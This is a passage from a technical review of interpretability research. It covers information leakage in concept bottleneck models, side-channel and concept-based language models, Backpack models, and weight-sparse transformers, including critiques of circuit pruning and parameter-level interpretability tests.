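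Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the answer. Researchers use three schemes:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels, and f learns to predict the answer from the true labels.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's scores.
- In joint training, g and f learn together, and the total loss is the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the concepts.

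The design depends on each score measuring only the concept it is named after. Researchers call it leakage when the score for bone spurs, for example, also reflects something else about the X-ray that f can use.

### A second attribute in one score

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with an example, simplified here. Cats and dogs both have fur, so the concept "fur" can't distinguish them. Suppose g gives cats a fur score of 0.9 and dogs a fur score of 0.7. Both scores mean "yes", so g is correct both times. But f can compute 10(s − 0.8), where s is the score, and get +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog.

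Joint training encourages this leakage. Under cross-entropy, a correct "yes" with score s has a loss of −ln s, which is 0.11 for cats and 0.36 for dogs. If the two animals are equally common, the average concept loss is 0.23, compared with zero for a score of 1. But the loss on the answer can fall from ln 2, or 0.69, almost to zero, because the score now distinguishes cats from dogs. Leakage therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below 3.

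Raising λ doesn't rule out leakage. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 add only 0.02 on average to the concept loss, and f can magnify the difference between them with larger weights, so leakage still lowers the total loss at any λ up to about 34. Similarly, a network can lower an L1 penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the downstream weights, without reducing the number of meanings any neuron carries.

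### Concepts that helped more than they should

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage with 36,369 X-rays and ten clinical concepts. They trained models that had only one of the ten concepts, and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the predicted arthritis grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column:

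| Training | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Predictor given true values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, any one concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten together. No single concept actually contains that much information about the grade, so the unit must have carried much more information than the concept it was named after.

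Margeloiu and colleagues thought that sequential training avoided the problem, since g learns its concepts before it has any reason to encode the answer, but the sequential models had a slightly lower error than the true value for nine of the ten concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found a much clearer case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained g on images of handwritten digits to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct label for both concepts was always "no". They then trained f to tell from the two scores whether a digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

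A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Some digits look more like a 4 than others, so the score also conveys something about the digit's general shape, even if g isn't trained to convey this.

Even meaningless concepts leak in this way. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images, labelled each image by which side it fell on, and again predicted odd or even:

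| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that read the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 meaningless concepts, most of the information the task needs gets through the bottleneck. A concept's usefulness to f is therefore poor evidence that the concept is related to the answer.

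### Leakage without a shortage of dimensions

Leakage and displaced superposition have similar causes. A designer limits what a unit should mean, but the task still rewards other information, so the network learns to encode it anyway. In both cases, someone who inspects the unit for its intended meaning can miss the rest. Unlike superposition, leakage doesn't require more features than dimensions. In the digit experiment, the two named concepts never varied, so all the information f received from the two units was leaked. Even a single leaked attribute would have been enough to raise the accuracy.

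In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, leakage occurred even though the bottleneck had enough units for every attribute in the data. There were three independent yes-or-no attributes, and the task was to say whether at least two were present. Two of the three units were each assigned an attribute, and the third was free. The simplest solution was for the free unit to represent the third attribute, but it did not do so consistently across repeated runs, and it sometimes also carried information about the other two. The three features shared three units without lining up with them, which is polysemanticity but not necessarily superposition, as in the example of two features rotated by 45 degrees.

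A shortage of units made the leakage worse. Without the free unit, the model had an AUC of 0.999, while a predictor given the true values of the two named attributes had an AUC of only 0.875. AUC is the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each of the two named units also detected the missing attribute fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.75.

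The two phenomena also differ in how they store information. Superposition works best for rare features, but the fur score can encode a second attribute even if that attribute is common. Scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 could represent every combination of two attributes without error, because f can use a few thresholds to read the second attribute from the small differences between 0.1 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.9.

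### Measuring and penalising leakage

If leakage is information that the scores add to the yes-or-no values, it can be measured in bits. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses this definition:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, ĉ the scores, c the yes-or-no values, and H the uncertainty that remains about y. In the fur example, one bit of uncertainty remains when f receives only a "yes" for fur, and none remains when it receives the score, so the leakage is one bit.

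*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures two kinds of leakage in four designs. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept carries about the answer, compared with the concept's true value. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for concept-task leakage and 0.012 for interconcept leakage, while the leakiest design, ProbCBM, scored 0.108 and 0.041. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 and 0.000, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a model uses its concepts to predict the answer. These figures come from one training run per design.

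One remedy is to penalise the extra information directly. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that ordinary training ensures that a unit can predict its concept but does not keep other information out. They add a loss term that pushes each unit to retain only information relevant to its concept. In the fur example, such a term would favour giving cats and dogs the same score.

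### What yes-or-no values prevent and what they cost

Rounding the scores is simpler. If f receives 1 for both 0.7 and 0.9, it can't distinguish the cat from the dog. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts were uninformative by design. A model that passed on scores was still highly accurate, while the accuracy of one that passed on yes-or-no values fell to about 0.5, as it should when the concepts are uninformative.

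However, rounding limits each unit to one bit without controlling what the bit means. In the experiment with random boundaries, 100 yes-or-no values still gave 78% accuracy. A long list of concepts can leak extra information through combinations of values, even when no single value can leak it alone.

Havasi and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on two tasks, predicting a warning score for hospital patients from 22 concepts such as "severe fever" and identifying 200 bird species from 112 concepts. Their yes-or-no models draw many sets of concept values according to g's probabilities and average f's answers. A probability of 0.7 still gives a less certain answer than 0.9, but f is trained only on true concept values, so it never learns to treat 0.7 as a sign of a dog.

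| Model | Hospital warning score | Bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training (λ = 0.1) | 48.0% | 82.7% |
| Yes-or-no values | 46.6% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no values, predicted in sequence | 48.5% | 81.7% |

The concepts were sufficient for both tasks, so missing concepts don't explain the lower accuracy in the second row. Havasi and colleagues attribute it to g predicting each concept separately, so it can't represent that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. In the third row, g predicts the concepts one after another, taking earlier ones into account. This recovers most or all of the lost accuracy, but judging by the training times they report, training takes roughly five to seven times as long.

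The comparison on birds probably understates how much yes-or-no values reduce species accuracy, because the models that used them trained for 150 passes over the data instead of 60 and had a more powerful f. The extra training may also explain another result that Havasi and colleagues attribute to leakage. The yes-or-no model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 68% of the birds, compared with about 48% for most models that used scores. But the independently trained score model also got 48%, and its training didn't reward g for leaking information. The jointly trained model with λ = 0.01 is better evidence of leakage, because it almost never got all the concepts right (0.1%) yet named the species correctly 82% of the time.

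Preventing leakage reduces accuracy far more when the list of concepts is incomplete. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) trained bird classifiers with only 22 concepts. An independently trained model, whose f cannot learn to use leaked information, was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed units was 73.3% accurate.

### Unnamed units beside the named ones

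Models of this second kind are called hybrid or side-channel models. They have separate units for the extra information, in the hope that the named units will encode only their assigned concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues' free unit shows that adding such units doesn't guarantee this. Havasi and colleagues had more success with yes-or-no units in the side channel, 20 for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. They trained the models on part of the concept list, and the side channel raised accuracy to the level of leaky joint models. When they averaged out the side channel's contribution at prediction time, accuracy fell back to that of a model without one, so the whole gain depended on the unnamed units.

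They also proposed a completeness score, which is the information that the concepts give about the answer divided by the information that the concepts and the input give together:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

When C = 1, the input adds no information beyond the concepts. A lower score means the input has additional information that a side channel could carry.

A side channel doesn't always stop a doctor from correcting a model's concepts. Havasi and colleagues found that corrections worked about as well as in a model trained on the full list of concepts, apart from a small gap on the bird data when only one or two groups of concepts were corrected. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless cites them for the claim that side channels sacrifice interventions. That claim has some support elsewhere, since Espinosa Zarlenga found that large hybrid models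 with ordinary joint training hardly responded to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is to add a training loss term that measures the error in the answer when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. This trains f to use the concepts when they are right, while the other units supply the information that the concepts lack. The 73.3% model was trained this way, and correcting its concepts improved its answers. Its concept predictions had an AUC of 93.7%, almost as good as the independently trained model's 93.9%. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this kind of leakage benign, and argues that there is no better option when the list of concepts is incomplete. A model without leakage makes many more mistakes, and its explanations are no more complete because they also omit the missing concepts.

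The argument about accuracy is convincing, but the evidence that the hybrid model reaches its predictions the same way as the independent model is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five units with the largest weights in f. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models share (4.5). However, this compares individual weights and ignores the combined effect of 500 small ones. A unit with larger activations also needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. The unnamed units probably matter a lot, because the hybrid model with several corrected concepts was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 corrected.

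A more direct test is to switch the side channel off and count how many answers change. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, do this by replacing the side channel's value with one that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. For a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs, they give a 95% margin of two percentage points, but the inequality they use gives about four. They report that existing models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing this dependence reduces it.

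A side channel can also take over computation unrelated to missing concepts. Debot and Marra point out that a linear f can't compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present". If a side-channel unit z is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, f can compute the answer as c₁ + c₂ − 2z. The two concepts contain all the information the task needs, but the model still depends on z because f is too simple.

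This is the closest case here to displacement, because a limit on one part of the model moves work into a part without the limit. It is displaced superposition only if the features in the side channel overlap, and they may not have to. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model had 500 unnamed units for a dataset of 200 species, enough for each species to have its own unit.

### Named concepts in language models

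Language models need side channels even more than image classifiers do, because no list of concepts covers everything that affects the next word. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes a text generator with named neurons, such as one for sport, that feed the final layer alongside unnamed ones. Turning up the sport neuron should produce text about sport, and it does when adversarial training keeps concept information out of the unnamed neurons. Without that training, steering works little better than chance. The named neurons can evidently detect their concepts even when the generated text depends on information in the unnamed ones.

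A much larger attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs that generates text by filling in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built a list of over 33,000 concepts and used it to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. A concept module between the transformer and the output layer splits the transformer's final vector into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. The score of every possible next word is exactly the sum of their contributions.

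Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, according to the company's own measurements. In experiments with models of different sizes, the concept module made training slightly less efficient, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder for their predictions.

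The exact sum helps trace a prediction back to the concepts, but it doesn't explain how the concepts got their values. The module has 4% of the parameters, and almost all the rest are in the transformer before it, where neurons and attention heads can still mix features. The trend toward known concepts contributing more to the output is encouraging, but those concepts may also encode information beyond their assigned meanings. A large contribution from a concept that leaks in this way would still count as progress on this measure.

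### Backpacks: fixed word senses and a free transformer

*Backpack Language Models* (2023) takes a different approach, in which the interpretable units belong to words. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, which are the same in every text. An ordinary transformer reads the text and decides how strongly each sense counts. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023), which applies the design to Chinese characters, writes the vector that predicts the next word as

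oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

where C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of the word at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ is the weight that the transformer gives it. The weights can't be negative. The score of each candidate word is the dot product of oᵢ with that word's own vector.

Suppose "bank" has one sense that raises the score of "loan" by 4 and another that raises the score of "shore" by 4. After "river bank", the transformer might weight the first sense at 0.1 and the second at 0.9, which adds 0.4 to "loan" and 3.6 to "shore". Because the sense vectors are fixed and the weights can't be negative, a sense that raises the score of "loan" in one text can't lower it in another. Context changes only the size of the effect, so researchers can identify a sense's role from the words it promotes most.

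The model learns the senses without labels for them, and they don't correspond to dictionary entries. In the English model, sense 12 promotes related words for almost every word in the vocabulary, and sense 3 promotes the words that often come next. Sense 14 links verbs to their typical objects and nouns to their modifiers.

The transformer that sets the weights is the unconstrained part of the model. If the weights didn't depend on context, the model would make the same prediction after "dog bites man" as after "man bites dog", because adding up the senses ignores word order. All of the model's use of grammar and context therefore has to come from the transformer. With 16 senses per word, the transformer sets 1,600 weights for each prediction from a 100-word text. A combination of senses can also promote a word that none of them promotes strongly alone, much as combinations of codes can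 in codebook features.

A list of clear sense vectors therefore shows what the model can add to a prediction, but very little about how it selects what to add. The transformer that does the selecting may hold many features in superposition, but this alone wouldn't be displacement, because the same may be true of any ordinary transformer.

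## Weight-sparse transformers: constraining almost every part of the network

The designs described so far, including the Backpack, each leave some part of the network unconstrained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI came close to constraining every part by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the residual stream's coordinates, called channels in the paper.

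### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. Most had eight layers and 2,048 stream channels. After every training step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and they kept half the entries, 0.2 and 0.1 would become zero.

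Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its entries. This fraction starts at 100% and usually falls steadily over the first half of training, ending at about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because the optimiser still computes an update for it, and a big enough update puts it back among the largest entries.

The rule also applies to biases and token embeddings. Three other choices support it:

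- Only the quarter of activations with the largest magnitudes pass through each point in the network. This applies to MLP neurons, to queries, keys and values, and to whatever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it.
- RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm, so that zero keeps its meaning. LayerNorm turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), while RMSNorm turns it into (2, 0, 0, 0).
- Attention heads work with only 16 dimensions each. Gao and colleagues found that small heads seemed more monosemantic, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

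### Why sparse weights constrain the stream

In an ordinary transformer, rotating the residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights leaves the outputs unchanged. In a weight-sparse transformer, the same rotation would violate the sparsity constraint, because a neuron that wrote to one of the 2,048 channels through a single nonzero weight would now need about 2,048 nonzero weights. The constraint therefore gives the residual stream a privileged basis, and the same argument applies to queries, keys and values.

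The rule also isn't open to the rescaling that lowers an L1 penalty, because rescaling doesn't change the number of zeros.

Sparse weights also reduce the number of nonzero virtual weights between layers. If one weight in 100 is nonzero, a neuron writes to about 20 of the 2,048 channels, and a later neuron reads from about 20. If both sets of channels were random, about 18% of such pairs of neurons would share a channel and so have a nonzero virtual weight, compared with almost all pairs in a dense network.

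A short post from the same team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, presents this as the method's big advantage, since the connections are guaranteed to be sparse and free of interference weights. This is true only if each channel carries a single feature. The rule limits how many channels a neuron can use, but many neurons can still use the same channel. With 8,192 neurons per layer and one weight in 100 remaining, about 82 neurons in each layer write to the average channel. If two of them represent unrelated features, every unit that reads the channel receives both.

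### Two parts with lighter constraints

Gao and colleagues made one part of the network fully dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The table adds a fixed amount for each pair of current and possible next tokens to the next token's score. Without it, the network would have to use some of its few nonzero weights to learn which tokens commonly follow each other.

This table is an unlikely place for displaced superposition. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. But each entry concerns one pair of tokens and doesn't depend on anything earlier in the text, so the table can't store a feature such as "inside a nested list".

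The residual stream is a more plausible place for superposition. The limit on activations applies to what each layer reads and writes, but not to the running sum. If 16 sublayers each write to a different quarter of the channels, most of the channels can be active by the end. Gao and colleagues found that activity in the stream became more concentrated as they made the weights sparser, but their measure, kurtosis, doesn't show whether each large value has only one meaning.

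### Circuits 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues measured interpretability by looking for the smallest part of a network that could perform a task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. A pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep, where a node is a single neuron, a single attention coordinate, or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. The algorithm froze the remaining nodes at their mean activations over the training text. It minimised the task loss and the number of nodes together until it reached the smallest set with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

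The remaining nodes and the nonzero weights between them form a circuit. At any given task loss, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with a similar loss on the training text.

Part of this difference probably follows directly from the rule. Gao and colleagues mainly measure a circuit by its number of weights. If ten neurons take input from ten channels, a dense model has 100 weights between them, while a sparse one might have 10 or 20. The sparse circuit is easier to read, but its lower weight count doesn't establish that its nodes have fewer meanings.

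The circuits are better evidence. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head attends to the position where the first neuron fired and copies the second neuron's value from it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine weights. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly find the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

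A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens and writes the result to channel 1249, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A second head compares this value with a fixed threshold and activates only inside nested lists. This head acts like a neuron, much as in the construction by Huben and Morris, but here the arrangement emerged in training without being designed.

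The explanation predicts two mistakes. The first head takes an average, so a very long nested list should dilute the signal and look flat. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested. Gao and colleagues confirmed both in the complete network, and the mistakes on long lists closely followed the activation of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so they may use a similar method.

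### The price in computation

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. Hardware accounts for much of the difference. Gao and colleagues report that on Nvidia's H100 graphics chip, the parts that multiply dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the parts that can handle scattered nonzero entries perform about 60 trillion. Better software could narrow the gap, but they argue it can't close it. Many neurons also stop firing altogether during training, which wastes more computation.

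For a fixed number of nonzero weights, widening the network lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller, which fits the capacity argument. But Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this limit as unresolved. Training for longer also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so in at least some runs the network became harder to interpret as it improved.

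These results all come from simple Python code with a small vocabulary. English prose presumably contains many more features worth representing, so a network with room for nearly every feature of simple Python might have to mix many features of prose.

### How much activation sparsity helps

Gao and colleagues varied the number of active nodes while keeping the number of nonzero weights and the width fixed. Moderate activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but stricter sparsity did worse than other settings on both measures. They usually let one in four nodes be active, a mild limit compared with the sparse model that Korznikov and colleagues trained, in which one MLP neuron in 1,024 could fire.

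Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless got very clean neurons. They looked closely at 20 randomly chosen neurons, and all of them responded to something specific, such as verbs for planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. The two results are compatible because Korznikov and colleagues scored individual MLP neurons, while Gao and colleagues counted the connections needed to perform a task across the whole network. A strict limit on activity could make neurons easy to describe while forcing the network to use more of them, or more complicated connections, for each task.

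Gao and colleagues also report that sparse weights let them keep more nodes active without the features becoming polysemantic. Limits on weights and limits on activations therefore seem to be partial substitutes.

### Concepts spread over several nodes

Some mixing of concepts remains in these models. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits, especially for harder tasks, often have concepts "smeared across a number of nodes" that also have other functions. They say this happens much less than in dense models, but give no figure. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may be the best solution, or that their networks are too narrow. Their layers have thousands of units, while the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders can have millions.

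To stop neurons from dying during training, they keep at least four nonzero weights for each neuron or attention coordinate. They suspect this also keeps some useless nodes alive, which would make a random sample of nodes look more mixed.

The short circuit diagrams also leave out many nodes and connections. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The simplified account omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues examined some nodes on ordinary training text as well as on the task, and found that only some had a single meaning in that text.

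### Information in the strength of an activation

A sparse circuit can also carry information in how strongly a node fires. Channel 1249 has roughly three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Recording only whether the channel is active would not distinguish a list from a nested list.

Gao and colleagues tested how common this is by allowing each node in a circuit only two values and measuring how much the task loss rose. Many circuits still worked. The results were noisy, but the restriction was generally less harmful in wider networks with the same number of nonzero weights, and more harmful in networks of the same width with fewer nonzero weights.

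Sparser weights gave smaller circuits whose nodes relied more on the exact strength of their activations. This looks a little like displacement, because information that several connections once carried might now be in the strength of a single activation, just as a concept score for "fur" can hide a second attribute. But the known examples are less worrying because neither mixes unrelated features. One is nesting depth, which is a single property with several levels. In the other, some attention keys grow steadily through the text so that the head favours recent tokens.

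### How rescaling can hide mixed nodes

While simplifying the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues sometimes removed a node and strengthened another to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition. Take two nodes whose activations depend on features f and g:

A = f + g

B = f − g

A later unit adds A and B, which cancels g and leaves 2f. If g never occurs in the task, a researcher can delete B, double A and still get 2f. The diagram then shows one node that stands for f, although the real network uses two nodes that each mix f with g. If a third feature shared the same two nodes, the rescaling would hide superposition as well as polysemanticity.

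Gao and colleagues therefore checked both nodes they had rescaled. Attention layers 2 and 3 both write to channel 1249, and the simplified circuit keeps only layer 2, at a greater strength. If layer 3 merely amplifies layer 2, a linear function of layer 2's output should be able to replace layer 3's contribution on all kinds of text. Removing that contribution raised the training loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with the linear function raised the loss by only 0.0007. In a similar test on the other node, removal raised the loss by 0.000269 and replacement by 0.000058.

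They conclude that the extra components are redundant and that superposition across the two layers is unlikely. That seems right for most of the effect, but both tests leave about a fifth of it unexplained, which could come from a second feature or from nonlinear amplification.

### Circuits that pruning may have invented

The most serious challenge to these circuits concerns the pruning algorithm and comes from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026). Drori also largely reproduced the main result, using two-layer models trained on simple English stories. He measured circuits by counting nodes rather than weights, which avoids giving sparse models a built-in advantage. On two of his three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

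Drori then tried to find circuits that couldn't be real. In one task, the model has to choose the pronoun that fits a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori changed the correct answers to nonsensical ones, "is" after male names and "when" after female names. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% probability. The real task needed only about ten nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method that extracts what a network does should not find any small circuit for a task the network never learned.

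Deleting nodes can create a new ability because the nodes of a network constantly add to and cancel one another's effects. Pruning searches through a huge number of combinations of nodes for one that gives the desired answer, and a combination can give that answer because it leaves out nodes that would have cancelled it.

In the ordinary pronoun task, Drori compared an attention head before and after pruning. In the complete model, the head attended strongly from the last word to the name. The pruned model had no query or key nodes left, so the head attended equally to every word. The model still gave the right answer because its remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and hardly at all to anything else. The pruned circuit is easy to understand, but it leaves out how the complete model finds the name.

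Some nodes even had a different meaning after pruning. Drori gives three examples:

- One node was negative for female names in the pruned model. In the complete model, it was positive for male names.
- Another showed the gender of the first name at the end of the sentence. In the complete model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name.
- A third distinguished questions from statements. In the complete model, its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict which kind of sentence it was.

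When a researcher labels nodes by their behaviour in a pruned circuit, the nodes may each have a single meaning only because most of the network has been removed.

Drori's last test ran the circuits on new inputs. In sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", the pronoun should match the first name. He pruned on sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model was right on 89% of these sentences and on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have relied on the wrong rule. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits got almost all same-gender sentences wrong. Runs that differed only in their random starting point and data order could produce circuits with opposite behaviour.

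### Normalization that strengthens a pruned circuit

Pruning can also succeed because of normalization. Suppose ten nodes each write 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream has length 10. The signal is 1 against a background of 10. If pruning keeps one of the ten nodes and reduces the background to length 1, the signal is 0.1 against a background of 1. The ratio is the same, and the final normalization scales both streams to the same length, so the remaining node appears to contribute as much as all ten did before pruning.

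Drori found that pruning shrinks the residual stream before the final normalization. When he forced the pruned model to use the full model's scaling factors, it needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. The normalization step amplifies small contributions, as it does in networks with softmax linear units (SoLU). In a SoLU network, this may be part of how the trained model works, but here it happens only because of the pruning.

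Fixing the scaling factors solved only part of the problem. The circuits handled same-gender sentences better in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the one with 1,024. Drori was surprised by this. He tuned the pruning settings separately for each case, and suggests he may have been lucky with them in one and unlucky in the other.

### How much of the critique applies to the original circuits

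Gao and colleagues replaced the activations of deleted nodes with their means, while Drori set them to zero because this gave him smaller circuits. He later wrote that using means might have been more faithful, but would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the pronoun task. His examples therefore show what can go wrong when researchers search for the smallest circuit, but they don't show that the published circuits for Python code are wrong. He limits his conclusion to the pruning algorithm and doesn't reject sparse training.

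Gao and colleagues don't seem to have published a formal reply. In a comment under Drori's post, a researcher who had run similar experiments calls the evidence of changed roles very clear. However, the researcher also reports that replacing nodes with their means usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with zeros. Another commenter suggests deleting different subsets of the unused nodes, chosen to do as much damage as possible, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions.

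In the original paper, Gao and colleagues anticipated part of the problem. Besides testing the circuit with everything else removed, they removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) therefore calls the circuits both sufficient and necessary, while acknowledging that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

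This answers only some of Drori's points. It confirms that the complete network uses these nodes for the task, which rules out circuits made of irrelevant parts. But a node could be necessary and still play a different role than it does after pruning. Drori's node for male names would probably pass the test, because the complete network seems to use it for gender too.

Drori also ranked nodes by how much the loss rose when he removed each one from the complete model. The circuits he examined contained few of the 20 most important nodes. Many of the missing ones were active on most inputs and had no apparent meaning. He suspects these nodes act like constants that keep other activations in their normal range, but nobody has ruled out that they carry mixed features.

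Gao and colleagues correctly predicted two of the network's mistakes, which is more convincing evidence than either kind of deletion because the mistakes occurred in the complete network on inputs not used in pruning. If the circuit were an artifact of pruning, the predictions would probably have failed. However, this evidence covers only one circuit, which the researchers chose partly because it looked simple. They also concede that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps activations between inputs.

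### Testing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from an otherwise unpruned network and recorded where the network's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules, as Python functions, that might describe those places.

To test a rule for when a weight matters, they removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. One weight in the model from Gao and colleagues seemed to matter on the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only on those two words reversed the whole increase, while restoring it everywhere else reversed none of it. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it where the rule applied reversed at least 75% of the increase, restoring it everywhere else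 reversed at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

The language model could have written a rule that fitted one piece of text by chance, so they repeated the test on new text. The last column of the table counts only weights that passed reliably across ten new samples:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
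| Sparse, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match the last column. Using another language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed reliably.

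These results don't depend on the pruning that Drori criticised, because the rest of the network stays in place. They support the view that sparse training itself makes a network easier to interpret, but the comparison is imperfect. Drori's dense model is only 128 channels wide, while his sparse ones have at least 1,024, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't show that the two models they compare perform equally well. Very few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, which also makes a rule harder to confirm.

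The 85% of weights without a reliable rule aren't necessarily mixed. The rules use only nearby tokens, so they can't easily describe something like "the subject of the sentence". For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, far below the threshold of 0.75, but a rule that could use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found neurons whose input weights had separate roles. In a neuron for numbers, the weights had nine roles, including different ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, some inputs to a neuron for verbs such as "whispered" and "announced" respond to those verbs, while others suppress the neuron on "thought", "would" or punctuation.

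This is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it may seem. The number neuron could combine several kinds of number into one feature, and the suppressing weights could make the other neuron more specific to speech. That neuron's input is also strongly negative on "is" and "are", but GELU turns large negative inputs into almost zero, so very little of that response reaches later layers.

### Reduced mixing and the case for displacement

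Some mixing remains in weight-sparse transformers, but it seems to have been reduced rather than displaced. Gao and colleagues report less smearing than in dense models of equal loss, and neither the smaller circuits nor the tests of individual weights suggest that mixing increased anywhere.

The capacity argument offers an explanation for what happened to the pressure toward superposition. A network that has more room, or that does less, is under less pressure to represent features in superposition elsewhere. Gao and colleagues gave features more places of their own by adding width, but the wider model is far more computationally expensive to run than the much narrower dense model with the same loss. At a fixed width, making the weights sparser raised the loss instead.

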